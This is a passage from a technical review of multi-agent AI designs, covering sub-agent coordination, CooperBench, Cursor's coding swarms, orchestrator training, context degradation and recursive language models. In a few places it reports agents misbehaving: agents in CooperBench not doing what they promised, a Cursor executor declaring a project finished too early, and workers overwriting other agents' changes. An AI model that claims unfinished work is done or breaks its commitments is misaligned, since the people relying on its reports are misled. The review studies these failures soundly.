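Even this fails if the sub-agents run at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. Each may choose a reasonable visual style that clashes with the other's. His second principle is therefore that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". For example, a programmer who writes a function also decides what it returns when it finds nothing, how it reports errors and which library it uses, often without telling anyone.

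Yan concluded that developers should rule out, by default, any design that violates either principle. He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order and, for very long tasks, a separate model that compresses the history. He accepted sub-agents that only answer a question, which was how Claude Code used them at the time.

An orchestrator can first make the important decisions it foresees, such as the size of the bird and the style of the artwork, and put them in both handovers. But many decisions only come up once the code is half written. Yan offered no measurements of how often this matters in practice.

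### CooperBench: two agents in one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and SAP measured the problem directly, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a project. In the cooperative setting, two agents get one feature each and work on separate machines. They can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's code or feature description. The evaluation program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

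The researchers wrote a joint solution for each pool of features, so they knew the features were compatible. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflicted, so agents usually had to coordinate. A small model resolved trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these would not count as failures.

For comparison, one agent received both features:

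| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

The abstract gives an average loss of 30%, but the average success rate in the table falls from 31.8% to 17.2%, a relative loss of 46%. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

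Sending messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts for most models, but made no significant difference to the success rate. Two changes that touch different lines can merge cleanly and still rest on incompatible designs.

The most common symptoms of failure were two agents building the same functionality (33.2%) and agents making incompatible design decisions (29.7%). Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its plan and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Yan's advice to share more context addresses only some of these failures, since in the largest group the agents already had the relevant information.

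A smaller experiment on 46 tasks found success rates of 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent probably added a feature that also had to work, which would make part of this fall unavoidable. If the features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, the success rate would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual results were worse, so coordination problems probably grew as well.

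CooperBench tests peers, so it is a harsh test of sub-agents, because an orchestrator has information about both features and can assign the shared code to one agent before work begins. Some successful pairs similarly agreed on the exact line numbers each would edit. All five models date from 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be capable of programming both features yet fail to share the work.

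### Cognition's revision

In April 2026, Cognition narrowed its objection. Yan (2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that models had become better at using tools and passing on context, and that some designs now worked in Cognition's own products. In these designs, several agents contribute advice or analysis, but only one writes code. Cognition still objected to groups of agents that write in parallel.

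One such design is a review loop in which a second agent checks Devin's code and Devin fixes the problems found. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Unexpectedly, the loop worked best when the reviewer and Devin shared no context beforehand. This can work, despite appearing to contradict the first principle, because the reviewer makes no design decisions that could conflict with Devin's. Devin, which knows what the user asked for, decides which findings to act on. Yan gives no rate of false alarms, so the figures don't show how much of the reviewer's work is useful.

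In another design, a cheaper main model can query a stronger one for advice. Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5, was not good enough at choosing when to send a query or what to put in it. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, because the main model could send each problem to whichever model handled that type best.

Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large task among child Devins, which goes further than the rule of one writer. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and to treat the children as if they had the managers' context. Cognition had to do extra work to get children to pass on discoveries that affected other agents. Yan calls unstructured swarms, in which arbitrary networks of agents negotiate, "mostly a distraction".

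He also doubts that we can learn much about ordinary software from impressive demonstrations in which many agents build something like a browser or a compiler. Success is simple to test in those cases, while most real projects depend on taste and judgement.

### Cursor's experiments, 2026

Cursor's browser was one of those demonstrations, and the company's three accounts of its work give an unusually detailed record of failed designs. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), the first design had no hierarchy. Agents used a shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same one. But agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

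Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed much of the waiting. The deeper problem was that, with no agent in charge, agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the project.

Next, Cursor separated the roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each round. Cursor then tried giving the planner's role to the executor, which had to plan, explore, supervise, review, edit and merge. According to Lin, the executor sometimes stopped at random, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

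Cursor's final design of that period used recursive planning. A main planner was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. It could create sub-planners for parts of the project, and workers did individual tasks in their own copies of the code. Each worker returned one report on what it had done, any concerns and any departures from the plan. The system also tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. When Cursor had required every change to be fully correct, one typo could stop progress while many agents tried to fix it at once.

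Cursor ran hundreds of agents for about a week, and they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor never meant the browser for outside use, and Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) that it fell far short of polished software.

The July experiment tested an improved system on a clearer task, building the database engine SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual. The agents could not access SQLite's source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor measured progress with millions of database queries that have known answers, and did not tell the agents about this test suite.

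After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. All four versions of the new system later reached 100%. The difference was clearest when Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker. The old system made 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate, but many of them seem to have come from agents undoing or repeating each other's work. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, compared with fewer than a thousand in the new system's full four hours. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents.

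Duplicated designs were the other large problem. Planners that didn't know about each other built the same component in different ways. The old Grok run produced 54 Rust packages, including three for SQL, while the new run ended with nine. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but Lin reports that the old system's engine had 64,305 lines, about six and a half times the new system's 9,908.

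Several changes dealt with the unstated decisions that Yan had warned about. Planners now had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no question was decided in more than one branch of the plan. Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to refer to the document in a form that the compiler checked. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts. Lin had written in January that workers could already handle these conflicts themselves, but wrote in July that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

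Cursor also tried three kinds of reviewers. One saw the worker's full record, another saw only its output, and the third saw only the codebase. None caught everything, and Lin suspects that combining them did much to keep quality up. However, Cursor did not publish a run without the reviewers, so their contribution is unknown.

The costs varied much more than the test results. The table uses the figures from Cursor's chart, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*:

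| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Cursor informally graded the runs that used only Opus or only Fable, so their quality is not directly comparable. In the cheapest run, the workers handled the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, while the Opus planner accounted for about two-thirds of the bill. Lin concludes that few moments in a large task need the strongest model, and that cheaper models can follow the plan once a strong planner has removed the ambiguity.

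Workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, and price explains only part of the difference from the Opus and Composer mix. The GPT-5.5 run also used far more tokens, 14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder, although the article attributes the gap almost entirely to pricing. The choice of planner also affected the total cost. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but the workers it directed used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run more expensive.

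Cursor sells this kind of system and makes the Composer model. SpaceX, which also owns Grok, recently bought Cursor's maker, so three of the four main configurations used a model from the same corporate group. Lin also reports dropping GPT-5.6 Sol from the test because it produced runaway loops and there was no time to fix them.

Because the experiment compares a new swarm with an old one, it gives good evidence that better coordination reduces wasted work, but it can't show that a swarm beats a single agent. The task was also unusually favourable because it came with a complete manual and a large test suite. Cursor withheld SQLite's source code, but the models may well have seen it in training. Willison had made a similar point about browsers, calling existing test suites "the cheat code" for such projects.

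### Learning how to divide work

Cursor's engineers improved the division of work mainly by rewriting prompts and rules. Developers can also train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. AOrchestra's small orchestrator instead learned by imitating recorded runs.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask in plain language, which model should do it and which earlier answers that model may see. For a programming problem, the Conductor might ask one model to design an algorithm and another to implement it. The worker models each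 answer a single prompt and have no tools, so they are simpler than the sub-agents discussed so far.

Training changed only the Conductor. A plan that the program could not read earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and one that led to the right answer earned 1. For each question the Conductor wrote 64 plans, and the training method compared each plan's reward r with the group:

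A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation.

If 16 of the 64 plans succeed and 48 are readable but wrong, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The successful plans get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the Conductor becomes more likely to write plans like the successful ones. Although the reward doesn't specify how to divide a problem, planning, checking and combining separate attempts all emerged during 200 rounds of training on 960 problems.

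The Conductor averaged 77.27% over seven benchmarks when its workers could reason at length, while GPT-5, the best single worker, averaged 74.78%. The gap was larger when every worker had a short limit on its reasoning. Under that limit, the Conductor scored 81.31% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and the best worker scored 75.25%. Nielsen and colleagues also let each worker revise its own answer over up to five turns, and the Conductor still did better with an average of three steps, so extra attempts alone are less likely to explain the gain.

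A smaller Conductor, with three billion parameters, learned to choose the same workers but scored lower on programming problems. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. They also let the Conductor call itself to revise a plan after seeing the result. This raised the average score on three benchmarks only slightly, from 61.93% to 63.00%, and used fewer than twice as many calls.

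Moonshot applied a similar method to sub-agents that use tools. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes an orchestrator that learns when to create sub-agents, how many to create and what to use them for. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. If training changed both, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or bad execution.

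The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final answer. r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, because otherwise the orchestrator tends to do everything in sequence. But r_parallel alone would encourage it to create many useless sub-agents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the answer is rewarded.

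Moonshot also limits each run by its "critical steps". For each stage, the program counts the orchestrator's steps and adds those of the longest-running sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest sub-agent's 40. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 20 reduces the count to 21, while adding ten more sub-agents with short jobs instead leaves it at 41. The measure therefore rewards a balanced division, but it does not count the extra work of those ten sub-agents, even though the user pays for their tokens.

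On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the system scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, sub-agents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but the company designed those tasks to reward parallel work. None of these comparisons holds total computation equal.

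*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that the maximum rose from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6. It also describes K2.5 as the only public industrial system in its sample whose developer disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

An outside test by Gao and colleagues was less favourable to K2.5, which ranked ninth of ten orchestrators in average accuracy (32.81, against 50.49 for GPT-5.4) even though it ran the most sub-agents at once. The test used a different program from Moonshot's and sub-agents based on other models, so K2.5 was not working under the conditions it had trained in. Training seems to have been more reliable at teaching K2.5 to use many sub-agents than at teaching it to get good results from unfamiliar ones.

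## Whether separate contexts prevent overflow and loss of focus

Sub-agents can prevent context overflow because each one reads part of the material in its own window, and only its report enters the orchestrator's window. It is less clear whether they prevent context degradation, the fall in accuracy that begins before the window is full. A bigger window solves overflow but may not reduce degradation at all.

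### When a task still overflows

Suppose an orchestrator with a context window of 200,000 tokens has to answer a question about twelve files of 30,000 tokens each. The files total 360,000 tokens, so they don't fit. If twelve sub-agents each read one file and return a 1,000-token report, the orchestrator reads only 12,000 tokens.

The same job may not overflow a newer model's window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, since revised) gives the window of GPT-5 (August 2025) as 272,000 tokens and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) as a million. The twelve files would still overflow GPT-5's window, but Gemini's could hold them and about twenty more. Overflow remains common with very large bodies of text, such as the 1,000 documents in one of the paper's tests, which total between 6 and 11 million tokens. It is also common in long runs. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens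 a turn fills a window of 200,000 in 100 turns and a window of a million in 500.

Reports can also cause overflow, since 200 of them at 1,000 tokens each would fill the smaller window again. A more serious problem is that they omit details the main agent may need. A 1,000-token report is a thirtieth of the length of its file, which is plenty for finding out which files call the login function. But when the task is to check whether any two files contradict each other, a sub-agent that has read only one file can't know which details matter. Twelve files make 66 pairs, and giving each pair to its own sub-agent would mean reading about 4 million tokens instead of 360,000.

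### What rereading costs

Shorter contexts also reduce how much text the model processes, because an agent sends its whole history with every call. An agent that adds k tokens a turn reads k · n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns. With k = 2,000 and n = 100, this is 10.1 million tokens. Five agents that take 20 turns each read 2.1 million in total, not counting the tokens needed to brief them.

Prompt caching makes the difference in the bill much smaller, because providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier call. If c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price, the bill for one agent, counted in full-price tokens, is

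k · n + c · k · n(n − 1)/2.

The table uses c = 0.1, a round figure for illustration. In the last two rows, every sub-agent spends extra turns finding information that a single agent would already have in its context.

| Arrangement | Tokens read | Bill with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 100 turns | 10.1 million | 1.19 million |
| Five agents, 20 turns each | 2.1 million | 0.39 million |
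| Five agents, 30 turns each | 4.65 million | 0.74 million |
| Five agents, 40 turns each | 8.2 million | 1.18 million |

Without caching, splitting the work among sub-agents saves 8 million tokens. With caching, the saving is equivalent to 0.8 million full-price tokens, and it disappears once the sub-agents need as many turns to rediscover context as to do the work. Caching favours the single agent because most of what it reads is already cached and billed at a tenth of the price, while anything a sub-agent has to rediscover is billed in full.

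Compaction interferes with caching. It rewrites the beginning of the context, so the next call is charged at full price for the summary and whatever follows it.

### How accuracy falls inside the window

The best-known evidence of degradation is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models that included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their answers became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. ZenML's summary, also titled *Context Rot*, lists several factors besides length, including how closely the question resembles the passage that answers it and whether the text contains distracting passages. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a database for retrieving selected passages, but others have since reported similar results.

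Zhang and colleagues add that the damage depends on how much of the text the task requires. They tested GPT-5 on three kinds of task, with inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens. In the first, the model must find one phrase in unrelated text, so the amount of relevant material stays constant as the input grows. In the second, OOLONG, the answers depend on nearly every line. In the third, OOLONG-Pairs, they depend on nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work.

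GPT-5 did well on the first kind of task as the input grew, and Zhang and colleagues write that frontier models can now reliably find single phrases in more than a million tokens. On OOLONG, with inputs of 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44%. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. The OOLONG-Pairs score may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the length of the text, since comparing every pair in one pass would be hard in a short text too. Still, a model's stated window is a poor guide to how much text it can use well.

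A code review contains all three kinds of work. Finding the function that checks passwords is like the first. Listing every caller that fails to check its input is like OOLONG. Finding two changes that are each safe alone but unsafe together is like OOLONG-Pairs. Separate contexts suit the second kind best because each sub-agent can go through its own part of the code line by line.

The models in these tests all date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may hold up better at the same lengths.

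### The argument for a single agent

If long contexts did not degrade a model's performance, splitting a context could only lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026) give a proof of this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that agents pass to each other in a multi-agent system. The messages are computed from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve chance. Anything that M reveals about Y must therefore have come through C. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

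I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, suppose exactly one of four files contains a bug and each is equally likely. The full text shows which file has the bug, which gives two bits of information. A report that narrows it down to the first two files gives one bit, and an orchestrator with only this report will guess wrong half the time.

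Let P(X) be the lowest error rate that any method can achieve when it sees only X. An agent that has C could write the messages M to itself and then apply the best method for answering from them, which would give an error rate of P(M). It might also have a better method available. So P(C) ≤ P(M), and an ideal single agent does at least as well as an ideal multi-agent system.

Real models use their context imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃, which has lost some of the relevant material or contains misleading additions. Under the theorem, M still can't contain more information about the answer than C does, but it may contain more than C̃. A good set of short messages can therefore serve an agent better than the full text if the agent uses its context badly enough.

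The proof has two other limits. It considers the best possible use of information but not the effort involved, so it leaves out the thinking budget, which is the subject of the paper. For example, a large number contains all the information about its prime factors, but they can still be hard to find. The proof also assumes that the messages depend only on C, but a performance optimiser that times a query learns something that wasn't in any agent's context. The argument still works if we suppose that the single agent runs the same timings itself, but then its context must hold the output of every tool call in the project. This makes C longest, which is when the agent is most likely to use it badly.

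### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela then compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates to reason before answering. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5, all from 2025.

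In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, a separate agent does each step, and another model call combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The parallel-roles design gives the same question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two question sets.

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Parallel roles |
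|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The single agent leads at budgets of 500 tokens and above, although its advantage over debate and parallel roles is less than a point at the largest budget. It also used far fewer thinking tokens than the larger budgets allowed. On FRAMES with the 10,000-token limit, Qwen3 as a single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3%, while parallel roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The multi-agent designs thus used several times as many thinking tokens for about the same accuracy.

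Tran and Kiela go further and say that above 100 tokens the single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best, but their figures contain exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8%, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary single agent and 43.6% for a single agent prompted to weigh several interpretations first. It is also hard to tell which systems are tied, because some of the printed confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding score.

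The multi-agent designs win at 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela attribute to the budget being too small for useful reasoning. Most of the gap comes from Gemini, which didn't keep to the limit, so the result is largely another effect of extra computation rather than better design. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65.4% in the sequential design with 281. Google describes the budget setting as a guide, not a strict cap. With Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which used equal amounts in both designs, the sequential design led by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

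The two systems also made different mistakes. In a sample of 1,175 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right in 124 and only the sequential design was right in 72. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often it drifted away from the question. Tran and Kiela also ran several generations of Gemini with no limit on thinking. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential design.

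To test the prediction about degraded contexts, the researchers damaged the text and looked for the point where the multi-agent system overtook the single agent. They used Qwen3 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When random words replaced 30% of the text, the single agent led 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the sequential multi-agent design led 22.5% to 20.0%. It also led slightly when 70% of the words were masked, but not when 70% were deleted or when up to 30 irrelevant sentences were added.

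This is weak evidence about the contexts of working agents. According to the paper's appendix, the experiment damaged the model's own reasoning after it had thought about the question and before it answered. The models had no source documents and relied on memory, since the published prompts give them only a question to answer. An agent whose window is full of test logs has a different problem. The closest test used irrelevant sentences, and the single agent stayed ahead, but thirty sentences are far less text than 100,000 tokens of logs.

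Tran and Kiela's experiments thus make a good case against splitting the reasoning on a short question among several agents. Tran and Kiela say that systems with tools were outside their scope, and they did not test the situation that most often leads a coding product to start a sub-agent, in which the relevant material is long and an agent has to search for it.

### Summaries and restarts

A system can also keep its contexts short without specialist sub-agents. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares the methods by representing each as a function, Π, that takes everything written so far and returns the part the model reads next. In an ordinary agent, Π returns everything. Compaction, document retrieval and recursive calls are other choices of Π.

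Compaction, the most common choice, replaces old text with a summary. Zhang and colleagues point out that this relies on some early details being safe to forget. In their tests, GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5% on research questions over 1,000 documents, too many for GPT-5 alone to read. On OOLONG, where nearly every line matters, compaction raised the score only from 44% to 46%, and on OOLONG-Pairs it made no difference. To save money, the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries, so a better summariser might have produced higher scores.

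Compaction can also come at a bad moment, such as halfway through tracing a bug. Instead, a system can stop an agent at a natural break, have it write notes, and start a new agent that reads them. If this happens every 20 turns, the five successive agents in the earlier example read the same 2.1 million tokens as five sub-agents, plus the notes. So the saving comes from shorter contexts and doesn't require a division of labour. However, the successive agents can't work in parallel.

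Some orchestrators already work almost like a single agent that restarts with notes. In AOrchestra's museum run, nearly identical sub-agents worked one after another, each starting with better notes than the last. Ruan and colleagues found a small gain from selecting context, which is weak evidence that good notes help.

### Context folding

Context folding puts the summary at the end of a subtask, where less is likely to be lost. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the agent two extra tools. "Branch" starts a subtask with its own instructions, and "return" ends it with a message about the outcome. The program then removes every step of the branch from the context and keeps only the message.

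A branch begins with everything in the main thread, including details that a handover might leave out, such as the December deadline for the old login path. Because the beginning is shared, when the branch ends the program can return to the calculations it cached just before the branch started, and doesn't have to process the main thread again. But a long main thread takes up space in every branch.

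Sun and colleagues tested this with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The folding and summarising agents had a window of about 32,000 tokens, which they could refill up to ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved before and after the same kind of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
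|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 32,000 | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Plain agent | 327,000 | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summarising | 32,000, up to ten times | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding | 32,000, up to ten times | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |

Before training, both short-context methods did worse than giving the agent a long window, because poor summaries and divisions of the work hurt them more than focus helped. After training, folding did about as well as the long window, answering four more questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus and solving five fewer tasks on SWE-bench.

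A training scheme with added penalties raised folding's scores to 62.0% and 58.0%. It penalised the agent for filling more than half the context window with work in the main thread, for straying from the subtask in a branch, and for failed tool calls. Under ordinary training, the main thread on BrowseComp-Plus had grown from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens, and the agent had finished fewer tasks within its limits. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to under 8,000 tokens in runs that processed more than 100,000 in total.

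The lead over the long window is substantial on BrowseComp-Plus, at eight points, but on SWE-bench it is three tasks out of 500. The specially trained agent made 96.5 tool calls per SWE-bench task, compared with 55.4 for the trained agent with the long window, so its lead wasn't due only to cleaner contexts. Running branches in parallel didn't help. The parallel version read 110 web pages instead of 80 and scored 61.3%.

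*FoldAct* (2025) gives one reason this skill is hard to train. Most actions affect the outside world, but a summary also determines what the agent reads from then on. As the agent learns to write different summaries, the situations it learns from also change.

### Recursive spawning

In Sun and colleagues' version of context folding, a branch can't open another branch, so there is only one level. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier allowed any number of levels. When a model in THREAD reaches a subproblem, it pauses and starts a copy of itself, which can start copies of its own. In the tested version, each copy receives the same worked examples as its parent and the last line the parent wrote, with the details filled in. The copy returns only what it prints at the end. If the task is to wash a bowl and put it on the counter, one copy looks for the bowl, further copies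 check the individual cupboards, and the main thread reads only where the bowl was.

On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in text form, GPT-3.5 solved 95.5% with THREAD and 53.7% as a plain agent. The best earlier method that didn't rely on stored experience reached 82.1%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which solved 98.5% with THREAD and 87.3% as a plain agent. Small models gained the most, with CodeLlama-7b rising from 23.1% to 91.0%.

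These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are now very old. They also combine the effect of separate contexts with that of the worked examples, which taught the model how to break up each type of task. When Schroeder and colleagues replaced those examples with a general set, CodeLlama-7b fell to 61.9% while GPT-3.5 stayed at 95.5%. A good part of the weaker model's benefit therefore came from being shown where to divide the work.

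### Recursive language models

In all the methods so far, the user's request still has to fit in the first agent's window. Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models remove this limit by keeping the request out of the model's context. The program stores the request as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and a way to access it. The model then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece, storing the results in other variables. Only a short extract of what the code prints enters the context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the window.

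An ordinary orchestrator has to write out each handover, which limits how many it can send. Here, a single loop can call a model on every file, whether there are 12 or 1,200. For OOLONG-Pairs, a nested loop can in principle cover every pair.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the recursive calls. In this test, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had the text in a file it could search. Scores are out of 100.

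| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, calls switched off | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

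The system in the fourth row keeps the text outside the context but has only one agent, and it does nearly as well as the full system on the two largest inputs. OpenCode, also a single agent here, does slightly better than both. When a question depends on a few passages in a huge collection, storing the text externally and searching it is enough to deal with overflow. Separate contexts begin to help on the two right-hand tasks, where almost all the text is relevant and a model has to read it closely piece by piece. Both of these inputs would have fitted in GPT-5's window, so the gain comes from avoiding degradation or from the extra reading. The samples were small, with 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs.

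Recursion can also multiply mistakes. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more errors in its code, scored 48% on OOLONG with one level of calls and 26% when those calls could make further calls. On the code questions, it did better with no calls. Costs also vary widely. The typical recursive run with GPT-5 cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but the average recursive run cost more because of a few runs where the model had trouble finding an answer.

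A later test by Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 on long chains of connected problems, which are difficult because of the amount of reasoning they require, not the length of the input. The recursive version raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, mostly through large gains in logic and chess, but the score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Hints on how to divide the problems raised these two scores to 32.0% and 46.0%, so the model could solve many of the parts but had failed to divide the problems well without help.

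## Whether a specialist role adds anything to the model's ability

Hints on how to divide a problem helped GPT-5.2 a lot in mathematics, so the instructions in a prompt can clearly matter. But many specialist prompts begin by assigning the model a role, and it's less obvious why that should help, since a role doesn't change the model's training.

### What a specialist is made of

A fairly typical specialist is php-pro, which PHP Architect's *Claude Code Subagents* (2026) recommends for PHP programming. Its instructions open with "You are a senior PHP developer with deep expertise" and continue with coding standards. The file that defines it also lets it read, write and edit files and run commands, and sets its model to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

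Those tools let the sub-agent do almost anything the main agent can, so they don't specialise it. It may even be weaker than the main agent, because it uses Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and the article dates from July 2026. Its other features are a job title and some coding standards. The standards are probably useful, but the main agent could follow them too.

The sample security reviewer in Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* includes more than a role. In the file as reproduced by the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), one line assigns the model the role of a code reviewer specialising in security. The rest is a checklist (injection attacks, faulty authentication, sensitive data in logs, unsafe dependencies), a format for the findings, three tools that only read or search, and a choice of model.

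An ablation, a test that removes or replaces one ingredient and keeps the rest, can show which parts of a specialist matter:

| Ingredient | How it could help | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Steers the model towards relevant knowledge and a suitable tone | Delete the persona, then try an unrelated one of the same length |
| Instructions and checklists | Supply a method and stop the model from skipping steps | Keep the persona but ask only for "a security review" |
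| Selected documents | Supply facts the model never learned, such as a project's rules | Withhold them, or give irrelevant ones of the same length |
| Restricted tools | Leave fewer wrong choices and block forbidden actions | Offer every tool with the same instructions |
| Different model | Brings more ability, or a lower price | Run the same specification on the main agent's model |
| Different trained weights | Add knowledge or habits through further training | Run the same prompt on the model before that training |

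Removing the six ingredients one at a time requires testing seven versions, including the complete one, while testing every combination requires 64. Removing one at a time can give misleading results when some ingredients only work together, such as an instruction to time a query and the tool that times it.

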